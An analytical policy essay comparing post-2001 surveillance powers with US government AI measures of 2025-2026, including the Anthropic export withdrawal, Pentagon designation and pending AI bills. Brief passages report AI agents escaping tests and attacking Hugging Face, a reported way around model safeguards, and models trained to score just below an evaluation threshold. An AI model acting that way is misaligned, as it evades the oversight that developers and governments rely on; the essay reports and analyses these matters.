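Democrats won control of both houses in the elections of November 2026. Supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the outgoing Republican Congress ended in January. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, as Congress had done with surveillance extensions in 2009 and 2023.

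Himes, who is in line to chair the intelligence committee, said openly that he wanted to move quickly because if Congress waited until early 2027, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, also wanted a renewal by the end of the year. By then Pulte, their main reason for voting no, had left. Wyden wanted to wait, and said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). More than 25 civil society groups urged Congress not to add the renewal to the defense bill, because members would have no separate debate or vote on it.

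The new Congress would have about ten weeks to act before collection had to stop, so the deadline alone did not require a December vote. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include Section 702, and on December 4 the statute remained repealed, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

### Buying the data instead

Agencies can also buy information they would otherwise need a court order to demand. Phone apps and advertising companies collect people's locations and browsing habits, and brokers resell this data. In 1986 Congress barred phone and internet companies from handing customer records to the government without legal process, but the ban does not cover brokers who get similar data from other companies.

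The Supreme Court made buying data more attractive in June 2018. In *Carpenter v. United States* it ruled five to four that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 case about dialed numbers, did not extend to a detailed record of someone's movements. Government lawyers concluded that the ruling applied only when agencies compelled companies to provide data, so agencies could still buy what was for sale to anyone. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden in January 2021 that it bought phone location data on that reasoning and had searched the American part of it five times in two and a half years. The NSA acknowledged in December 2023 that it bought records of internet traffic, some of it entirely within the United States.

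A panel of advisers to the director of national intelligence warned in a report declassified in 2023 that data sold on the open market covers nearly everyone and can reveal what agencies could once learn only by targeting a particular person. Officials reasonably argue that a spy agency should not be the only organization unable to buy this data. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for these purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, says the government now wants to apply AI to the data it buys.

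Payments have given police access to phone records as well. Under a program first called Hemisphere, the White House's drug policy office has funded searches of AT&T's phone records. Wyden wrote in November 2023 that police could use it to search more than a trillion domestic call records a year, usually without a judge's approval, and could trace a suspect's contacts and those people's contacts. The program dates from 2007, so it was not created to replace the NSA's, but it meant that police could still trace contacts this way after the government's own database was abolished.

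### The emergency, the war and the permanent powers

Presidents renewed Bush's proclamation of a national emergency every year through at least 2025. The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force needed no renewal. In 2014 the Obama administration applied it to the Islamic State, which had broken with al Qaeda and was fighting it. In 2017 a House committee voted to repeal the authorization, but House leaders removed the provision before the full House could vote. Congress can end old war powers when few people want to use them. In December 2025 it repealed the authorizations for the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, but left the 2001 law in place.

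Delayed-notice searches have moved further from their original justification than any of the PATRIOT Act's other permanent powers. In the year to September 2013, investigators made 11,129 requests for delayed-notice warrants or extensions. Only 51 concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. The provision had always allowed these searches for other crimes, but Congress passed it as part of an antiterrorism law.

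### The outcomes compared

| Measure | Start | Planned end | End, or latest status | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency | September 2001 | One year unless renewed | Renewed every year through at least 2025 | Legal authority |
| Authorization of force | September 2001 | None | In force | Statute |
| Stellar Wind | October 2001 | About every 45 days unless renewed | Ended in early 2007 | Practice, under FISA |
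| Bulk internet metadata under FISA | July 2004 | About every 90 days unless renewed | Ended December 2011 | Practice, in part |
| Bulk phone records under Section 215 | May 2006 | About every 90 days unless renewed | Ended November 2015 | Practice, in narrower form until 2019 |
| Replacement phone records program | November 2015 | December 2019 | Stopped early 2019; authority lapsed March 2020 | Nothing |
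| Wider business records power | October 2001 | December 2005 | Lapsed March 2020 | Practice, in older investigations |
| Roving FISA wiretaps | October 2001 | December 2005 | Lapsed March 2020 | Practice, in older investigations |
| "Significant purpose" test | October 2001 | December 2005 | Permanent since 2006 | Statute |
| Delayed-notice searches | October 2001 | None | In force | Statute |
| Looser rules for national security letters | October 2001 | None | In force, with limits added in 2006 and 2015 | Statute |
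| Section 702 | July 2008 | December 2012 | Repealed June 2026; collection may run to March 2027 | Practice |
| TSA and Department of Homeland Security | 2001 and 2002 | None | Operating, with larger budgets | Institution |
| Director of National Intelligence | December 2004 | None | Operating, with less than half its early 2025 staff | Institution |

The blame account best explains what happened to the powers with end dates, provided it includes the effect of transition clauses. The invented senator renewed because she expected to lose 5 points from a lapse and only 2 from renewal. If a transition clause keeps nearly all the surveillance running, so that voters would blame her only a tenth as much, her expected loss from a lapse falls to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. That is less than she would lose from renewal, so she can vote no. Transition clauses cannot be the whole cause of the lapses, since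 Congress usually renewed the powers despite them. Each of the three long lapses also involved a dispute that made renewal politically harder: immunity for telephone companies in 2008, the wiretaps of Carter Page in 2020, and Pulte in 2026.

Gross's argument about normalization fits the permanent powers better. Officials have used delayed-notice searches mainly in drug cases, and they now use Section 702 for counterintelligence, cybersecurity and vetting travelers. Fading fear explains less, because the number of Section 702 targets nearly quadrupled in the last ten years even though the country has gone 25 years without another attack on the scale of September 11. Higgs's ratchet describes the overall pattern, since most of the powers are still broader than they were before the attacks, but it cannot explain why the business records law returned fully to its earlier scope.

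None of the four accounts predicted that the NSA would abandon two programs on its own. In both cases, people with access to classified files had asked what the program achieved, and the agency had little evidence of results to give them.

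## Government AI measures and crisis planning, 2025 to 2026

By early December 2026, no AI system had caused harm on the scale of September 11. But the US government had used national security law against an AI company twice in one year, and members of Congress had proposed three major bills that would let officials block a dangerous model. The Justice Department assembled much of the PATRIOT Act from proposals that predated the September 11 attacks, so after an AI attack, officials would probably start with laws and proposals that already existed.

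### Early access to new models

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. The Trump administration, which had promised to free AI companies from regulation, took some weeks to settle on a response. The White House planned to unveil an executive order on May 21 at a ceremony with the heads of leading technology companies. It called off the event at the last minute because the president and his advisers had concerns and technology executives objected, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A leaked draft would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before their release. The order Trump signed on June 2 cut this to at most 30 days.

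The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers who volunteer can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. They can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and help officials select those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

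The trigger therefore depends on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

No judge takes part in the designation, and the order gives companies no right they could enforce in court. The order has no expiry date, though any president can revoke it. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which was less than 15 months old. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's. As with surveillance, an activity that ends when an order is revoked can resume under a new authority.

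The Congressional Research Service also found gaps in the order, which did not define a covered frontier model, provided no new money, and depended on developers' willingness to take part. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government showed that it had another way to get what it wanted.

### The withdrawal of two models

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, on June 9. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commerce Department cited national security on June 12 when it ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew the models for everyone. They returned on July 1, after 19 days.

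Amazon had apparently reported a way around the models' safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary", because it did not follow from any formal test or agreed threshold. The June 2 order had called for such a test, but agencies still had seven weeks to develop it. The article added that the government's poor relations with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

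The legal basis was awkward too. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this rule fits chatbots poorly. A model's answer does not exist until the user asks for it, and the Commerce Department's export office had said that potential access alone does not count as a release. The department could in principle have added the models themselves to its list of controlled items. But the category that would have covered a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

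Justice Department and NSA lawyers faced a similar problem in 2004, when they used a provision written for a single suspect's phone line to justify collecting internet metadata in bulk. In both cases, officials had no suitable law and stretched an existing one. The lawyers in 2004 had to persuade a judge before the court-approved collection could begin, but the Commerce Department's directive took effect before any argument about its legality, and few lawsuits could have reached a judgment in 19 days.

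### Voluntary review or licensing

On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested this and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

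Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that through these steps the president now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who sees them early and when the public gets them, without explicit authority from Congress. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries that nothing would stop a president from using this power for favors, for instance by secretly naming his own party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election.

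The administration denies that it licenses models. The June 2 order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presented the order as a way to encourage innovation and strengthen the country's cyber defenses.

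The order's disclaimer covers only what that one section authorizes, so it does not limit what the Commerce Department may do under export law. An article in Just Security argued that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in a statute. That is probably right about a formal system, but in June the administration delayed or interrupted the release of three models without formally requiring permits.

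Conner's argument is convincing about the effect of those weeks. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its two best models, so it had an obvious reason to agree to a request. It is less certain that the government would have punished a refusal, and one summer's launches are a small sample. A licensing system would also normally give a company published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration created an arrangement with the main burden of a license, waiting for permission, but without those protections.

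Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, and the White House kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators had written to ask for details. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

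There is a case for keeping the test itself secret, because publishing it could help developers train a model to score just below the threshold, or show foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA most. Those risks do not explain why the procedures must also be secret. Senator Ron Wyden made the same distinction in 2011 between secret methods and secret law. A public threshold would also have weaknesses. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* explains that the computing power used in training is easy to measure and known in advance, but that a developer can make a model much more capable after training without crossing a threshold based on that measure.

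### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The export order was the second time in 2026 that the government had used a security law against Anthropic. The first dispute was over how the military could use Claude. The Defense Department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from countries it regards as adversaries. MeriTalk explains that the label stops military contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

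Hegseth made two designations under separate statutes, according to Anthropic's court brief (Anthropic, 2026), so the company had to fight in two courts. One designation rested on a military procurement law, and Anthropic challenged it in a federal trial court in California. The other rested on a 2018 law on the security of the government's supply chains. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that this law gives a company 60 days after being notified of a designation to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

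The California court blocked the first designation in March while the case continued. In August it ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech.

The Washington court, by contrast, leaned toward the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI technology during an armed conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, Anthropic argued that the law required Hegseth to look for less intrusive measures first, and that the military could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the military's needs. The Defense Department reviewed the designation and reaffirmed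 it in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

On September 25 the Washington court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

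The two rulings concern separate designations under separate laws, so they do not formally contradict each other. In practice, the government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep the label. The Washington court's reasoning could also be used to call any AI developer a risk, since every developer can influence its own models.

When an internet company declined to help with Stellar Wind, the NSA went ahead without it. In 2026, by contrast, the government responded to a company's conditions by declaring the company a danger. One of those conditions concerned mass surveillance, so the case also affects whether a supplier can refuse to take part in surveillance programs like those that followed the 2001 attacks.

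On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt the most advanced AI models faster. Its classified annex was due within 90 days, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

### The accord and the task force

In late September, Trump and six AI firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

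On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

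The choice of leader suggests the White House sees AI largely as a matter for the security agencies, though the task force also includes a consumer protection regulator and a personnel official, and is instructed to consult consumers and religious organizations. Clayton's second post, as acting national cyber director, also makes him one of the officials the NSA's director must consult before designating a model. His office has shrunk, but he has gained influence in a field Congress did not have in mind when it created his job.

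On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for controlling models and reviews by company boards are due in January.

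| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Public? | End date or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access order | A model's score on a test of cyber capabilities | NSA director | The order is; the test and framework are not | No end date |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | National security concerns, apparently after a report of a way around safeguards | Commerce Department | The action was; no threshold existed to publish | Lifted July 1; the power remains |
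| Supply-chain designation under the 2018 law | A finding that a supplier is a security risk | Defense secretary | Yes | In force in mid-November |
| Safety accord | A company's signature | Companies, on dates agreed with the task force | Announced publicly | Nonbinding; first deadline December 31 |

None of these four measures required a new vote in Congress. Stellar Wind also began on the president's authority alone, but the 2026 measures are much less secret and have so far restricted companies more than individuals.

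### Bills waiting in Congress

Three bills would write the government's role into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison mentions no expiry date for any of them.

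The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this requirement as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Independent organizations would check the models.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent checks, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original version in July with members of both parties, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explained that this version gave federal rules precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte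 has not formally joined, drops that provision.

The strongest of the three is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one House Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. A unit of the Commerce Department could limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and effectively ban AI research that runs without human involvement.

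Most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force, but the commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of the standards and inspections meant to inform those orders would not be in place until the middle of 2028. The new surveillance powers after 2001 also came years before the oversight board. This sequence is understandable, since a power to halt models is easier to set up than a system of inspection, but it means that the bill's bluntest power would be the first one tested in an early crisis.

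Congress has other proposals to draw on. One bipartisan bill would require a kill switch for advanced AI systems. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports such a switch for models that "go rogue". Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Elizabeth Warren has proposed pausing the development of advanced AI.

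The Justice Department's 2001 draft revived several requests that Congress had refused. If the same thing happened after an AI attack, the most likely requests would include those that failed or fell short in 2026: 90 days of government access instead of 30, compulsory approval before release, and a military right to use any model for every lawful purpose. However, the AI proposals come from more varied sources than the surveillance proposals did in 2001. The Justice Department had written most of those, and it wanted the powers for its own investigators. Several of the AI bills come from legislators who want to restrain companies, and some of those legislators also distrust the administration. An attack would strengthen both these legislators and officials who want new government powers, and which drafts became law would depend partly on who held power in Washington at the time.

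### Planning for the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It could start with a person misusing an available model or with a group of AI agents escaping from a company's own tests.

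The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of regulation passing in October, but wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. They expected Democrats to move fast against AI but run into two difficulties. Much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, and people can already download many capable models that no company can recall. Downloadable models also limit the export controls and halting orders, which work only on models that a company still controls.

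Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The insiders are unnamed, and some of them benefit if Congress comes to them for advice, so their guesses are better evidence of what the companies are preparing for than of what will happen. OpenAI said it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. A Democratic aide cited the parties' cooperation during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic as a sign that they could act together in an emergency.

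Congress has itself linked AI to September 11. In August 2026 the House Intelligence Committee published a review of the September 11 commission's report that included warnings about AI. The review grants no new powers, but the commission's original report led to the creation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence within months, so a committee's findings can become the basis for government action once there is pressure to act.

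China's leaders issued a more conventional national emergency plan in February 2025. It lists AI security incidents among the emergencies officials must prepare for. The plan is public and has no set end date. It assigns more serious emergencies to higher levels of government, so an AI incident would fall into an existing chain of command. The American measures of 2026 deal mostly with which models companies may release and to whom, and much less with who would take charge after a model caused a disaster.

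## How far an AI attack would resemble September 2001

People who expect an AI attack to repeat the history of 2001 rarely spell out every step of their argument. The full argument is as follows.

1. An AI system causes harm so sudden and severe that the public demands action.
2. The country's leaders treat the harm as an attack on the nation and put security agencies in charge of the response.
3. Officials meet the demand with measures they drafted earlier.
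4. They keep part of the response secret.
5. Companies that have the data or technology the government needs cooperate.
6. After the fear fades, the government gives up its new powers slowly and only in part.

If all six steps happened, a single AI attack could leave behind broad, partly secret powers that last for decades. They all happened after September 11, but we can't tell from one case whether they usually happen together. If each step had an independent 80 percent chance, all six would happen only about 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶). The chance would be higher because the steps reinforce one another. For example, a government that believes it faces an enemy has more reason to keep secrets. Some lasting measures also need fewer steps. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in public and without any company's help.

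### Shock and framing

On September 11 the harm was visible at once, but early estimates of the death toll were too high. Brian Michael Jenkins, a terrorism researcher, recounts in the Soufan Center's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026) that officials asked for 11,000 body bags. The count of missing people peaked near 6,900 in late September, while Congress was considering Ashcroft's draft. The final toll at the World Trade Center was 2,753.

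A cyberattack on banks or power companies might kill few people directly, and investigators might need weeks to work out who or what caused it. Both could weaken the demand for action. But uncertainty can also alarm people, and in 2001 it made the danger look larger than it was.

The hijackers were foreigners who meant to kill, and hardly anyone blamed the companies that built the airliners. After an AI attack, the company that built the system might be a main suspect. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI's experiments attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Newport called the experiments reckless in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that OpenAI took a common technology, removed its restrictions and released it into a poorly contained environment. Other commentators warn of "rogue agents", which blames the AI itself.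 If a foreign spy service had instructed the agents, the same damage would look like an act of war.

Even so, a president has practical reasons to prefer the security framing. Healy told Congress in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* that a president can use most standby national emergency powers with little more than a signature. There is no comparable set of powers for defective products, which officials usually have to investigate before they can act. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that security control of advanced AI is inevitable because states are powerful and the risks are real. He fears it will put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and asks for security measures that distribute power as well as concentrate it.

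### Earlier plans, secrecy and cooperation

The record most strongly supports the step about earlier drafts. Much of the PATRIOT Act was drafted before the attacks, and the AI bills of 2026 are already written. The invasion of Iraq suggests that a shock can also revive plans that have little to do with it. In 1998 a group of foreign policy conservatives urged President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein. Bush campaigned in 2000 for a "humble" foreign policy, and when he took office the group was one faction among several. Nobody found evidence that Iraq had helped with September 11, but the attacks made the faction's general argument that the country could not tolerate hostile states with dangerous weapons far more persuasive to a frightened government.

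An AI attack could strengthen a faction in the same way. If one person used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, the attack might give more influence to people who mainly fear that AI will escape human control, or to people who mainly want to stay ahead of China. But the shock alone would not settle the matter. Congress authorized the Iraq war 13 months after September 11, following an open debate and a long campaign by the administration to persuade the public.

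Stellar Wind relied on secrecy because suspects who know about a wiretap stop talking. Limits on AI models are harder to hide. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, every customer could see it, but officials have kept the standards behind such decisions secret. Matthew Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned a House subcommittee that government use of commercial AI may combine state secrecy with corporate secrecy. Anyone suing over such a system's mistake would then have to overcome both.

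The telephone companies had useful records in 2001 but no part in the attacks, whereas an AI developer whose model was involved in an attack would be a suspect as well as a source of information. It might cooperate eagerly in the hope of leniency, or say as little as possible for fear of lawsuits. Congress resolved a similar conflict in 2008 by giving the telephone companies immunity, and AI developers would have good reason to ask for the same. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a company may also refuse to cooperate, and that the government may punish it for refusing.

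### How much the government gave up

The harshest early measures ended. Jenkins recalls that investigators found no links to terrorism among the 762 foreigners the FBI rounded up, some of whom it held for months. From 2002 the government also made about 80,000 foreign men, nearly all from Arab or Muslim-majority countries, register, give fingerprints and report their movements. It deported thousands of them but convicted none of a terrorist crime. Supporters can argue that the program deterred others, but nobody can check whether it did. The government stopped using the registry in 2011 and abolished it in 2016.

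Surveillance powers lasted longer on the whole, and the prominent disputes over Section 702 can make it seem that Congress reconsiders them more often than it does. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center reminded Congress that Section 702 is one of the few surveillance authorities with a sunset clause. Declared national emergencies also tend to accumulate. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, 54 are still active, up from 30 in 2013.

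### What has no parallel in 2001

Shortly after September 11, more than half of Americans told pollsters they trusted the federal government most of the time. By the mid-2020s, only about one in five did. In Davis and Silver's survey, people who distrusted the government were less willing to give up liberties. Guariglia notes that the public distrusts both AI and government surveillance. A frightened public in 2027 might therefore support strict rules for AI companies more readily than new powers to watch people. The public would probably also blame officials who had let the industry regulate itself, whereas Bush's approval ratings rose sharply after the 2001 attacks.

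The new surveillance had no visible effect on most Americans, but withdrawing an AI model disrupts every business that uses it, so restrictions on AI would have powerful opponents from the first day. If the blame account is right, those restrictions should end sooner than any surveillance introduced with them. Anthropic's two models were back in 19 days, which is consistent with this prediction but is only one case.

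Open-weight models push the response in the opposite direction, because nobody can recall them once they have been downloaded. A government that cannot control these models may try to monitor the people who use them, or the computing power those people rent. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large AI models. The proposal relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. An attack with a downloaded model would give officials a strong argument for extending such checks to Americans, which would resemble the response in 2001 much more than an order to a single company would.

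### What people infer from the comparison

Several former officials used the 25th anniversary of September 11 to argue that the government should act before an AI attack. *The 9/11 Lesson for AI* (Lawson 2026) collected their statements to criticize them. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University told the House Intelligence Committee that AI resembles the threat of 2001 because it does not fit existing categories, and that the most important information is now inside private companies. Jen Easterly, who once led the government's cyber defense agency, wrote that signs of danger are often visible but nobody puts them together in time. Philip Bobbitt, a security official under Clinton, predicted engineered diseases and AI-designed cyberattacks on infrastructure.

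Lawson draws the opposite lesson, arguing that officials before 2001 had "over active" imaginations and were so absorbed by cyberterrorism and biological weapons that they neglected the simpler threat from al Qaeda. Experts had been predicting an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since 1991. As a student intern in 1999, Lawson compiled reports on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway but failed in its attempts to use anthrax. In *The Day After 2* (2026), he extends the criticism to AI companies' crisis planning. He writes that predictions of catastrophe follow a script in which disaster is inevitable, the public panics and Washington acts only afterward.

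Lawson is right that an expert's worry is not evidence of a threat. His account of 2001 is less convincing. The government lost track of al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar because agencies did not share what they knew about two named men, and less interest in anthrax would probably not have fixed that. His comparison also underrates how much the technology has changed. Finding flaws in software used to take great skill, but Guariglia, a critic of security agencies, told Congress that AI has dramatically reduced the skill required.

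Jenkins describes a case in which imagining an unlikely disaster helped. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, he led a team that listed possible future attacks, and an aircraft hitting a tower topped the group they considered unlikely but catastrophic. Security staff objected that they couldn't put missiles on the roof. The building's director insisted on a response anyway, so the managers installed emergency lighting, marked the handrails, kept smoke out of the stairwells and held regular evacuation drills. The 1993 evacuation had taken more than seven hours, but in 2001 about 15,000 people escaped in well under two. None of these measures gave anyone new power over others, so they could stay in place indefinitely without doing harm.

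*Misunderstanding 9/11* (Byman 2026) examines what analysts got wrong after the attacks. The mistake most relevant here was to treat September 11 as a sign of worse to come, when it turned out to be exceptional. Later attacks in Madrid, London and Paris killed far fewer people. Byman's lesson is "not complacency but calibration". The Soufan Center's book, to which Byman contributed, lists four other errors. Analysts underestimated what steady pressure could do to terrorist groups, assumed that every lawless region would become another Afghanistan, ignored rivalries among jihadists, and overestimated America's ability to remake other societies.

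Writing permanent law for the worst attack imaginable after a single AI attack would repeat the mistake made after September 11. But doing too little would be an easier mistake to make than it was in 2001. Al Qaeda needed years and nineteen men willing to die. Someone who finds a successful way to attack with an AI model can copy it, and the next model will be more capable. Defenders, however, can use one software repair to close the same hole everywhere. Officials would have to learn quickly whether the method still worked, and they could infer little about that from the death toll.

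*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) argues that growing fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened. Recent history shows that presidents can do this. According to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025), presidents once declared most emergencies, other than those for economic sanctions, in response to sudden events such as September 11 and Hurricane Katrina. In 2019 Trump declared one to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused the money, although illegal crossings were near a 40-year low and he said he "didn't need to do this".

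Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin conclude that many emergency powers have become almost unlimited, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). However, the government's main AI measures of 2026 relied on export and procurement laws that are always available, so limits on emergency declarations alone would not have stopped them. Acting early can also be justified when waiting would make the harm irreversible. Frazier has supported preparation. His *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) examines how state constitutions would keep governments running, and which powers legislatures might need and for how long.

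### AI analysis of data already collected

In 2001 the NSA could collect far more than its staff could read, which gave people a protection that wasn't written into any statute. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center argues in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are removing that protection.

One of her examples is SOMALGET, an NSA program that recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Suppose, with invented figures, that people there made a million calls a day, averaging three minutes each. Listening to all 50,000 hours would take more than 7,000 analysts, each listening for seven hours a day. The NSA could store all the calls but listen to very few. An AI system that transcribes and summarizes speech could go through all of them.

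Patel shows how this affects three rules that protect Americans whose messages the government collects while targeting foreigners.

- **Deletion.** Agencies must normally delete information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides that it has intelligence value. A model can write such justifications by the thousand, and an official who signs thousands of them is no longer checking much.
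- **Masking.** Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name must file a request. A model that compares several reports may work out who the person is without any request.
- **Queries.** The rules on searching for Americans apply when someone enters a name, email address or similar term. A model responds to meaning. If an analyst asks who is organizing a protest, it may produce an American's name that nobody typed.

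The last of these could also undermine the FBI's yearly count of searches for Americans. Congress would learn little from that count if agents could get the same information by asking a general question.

Computers were searching these databases long before 2026, and Patel acknowledges that the NSA had sophisticated tools by 2013, but those tools found messages that people then had to interpret. Guariglia argues similarly that many privacy protections once depended on the high cost of following anyone. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) applies the idea to the presidency, whose power was still limited by what people could do even as it expanded in the past.

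AI could also protect privacy if agencies designed it to. A model could discard irrelevant messages before any person saw them, and software can log each document a model opens. Patel's warning about missing paper trails therefore applies more to bad design than to the technology. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, argues for keeping these systems observable by humans. Patel's concern about models inventing facts may fade as they improve, but her concern about predictions will be harder to resolve. If a model flags someone who never commits a crime, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the crime.

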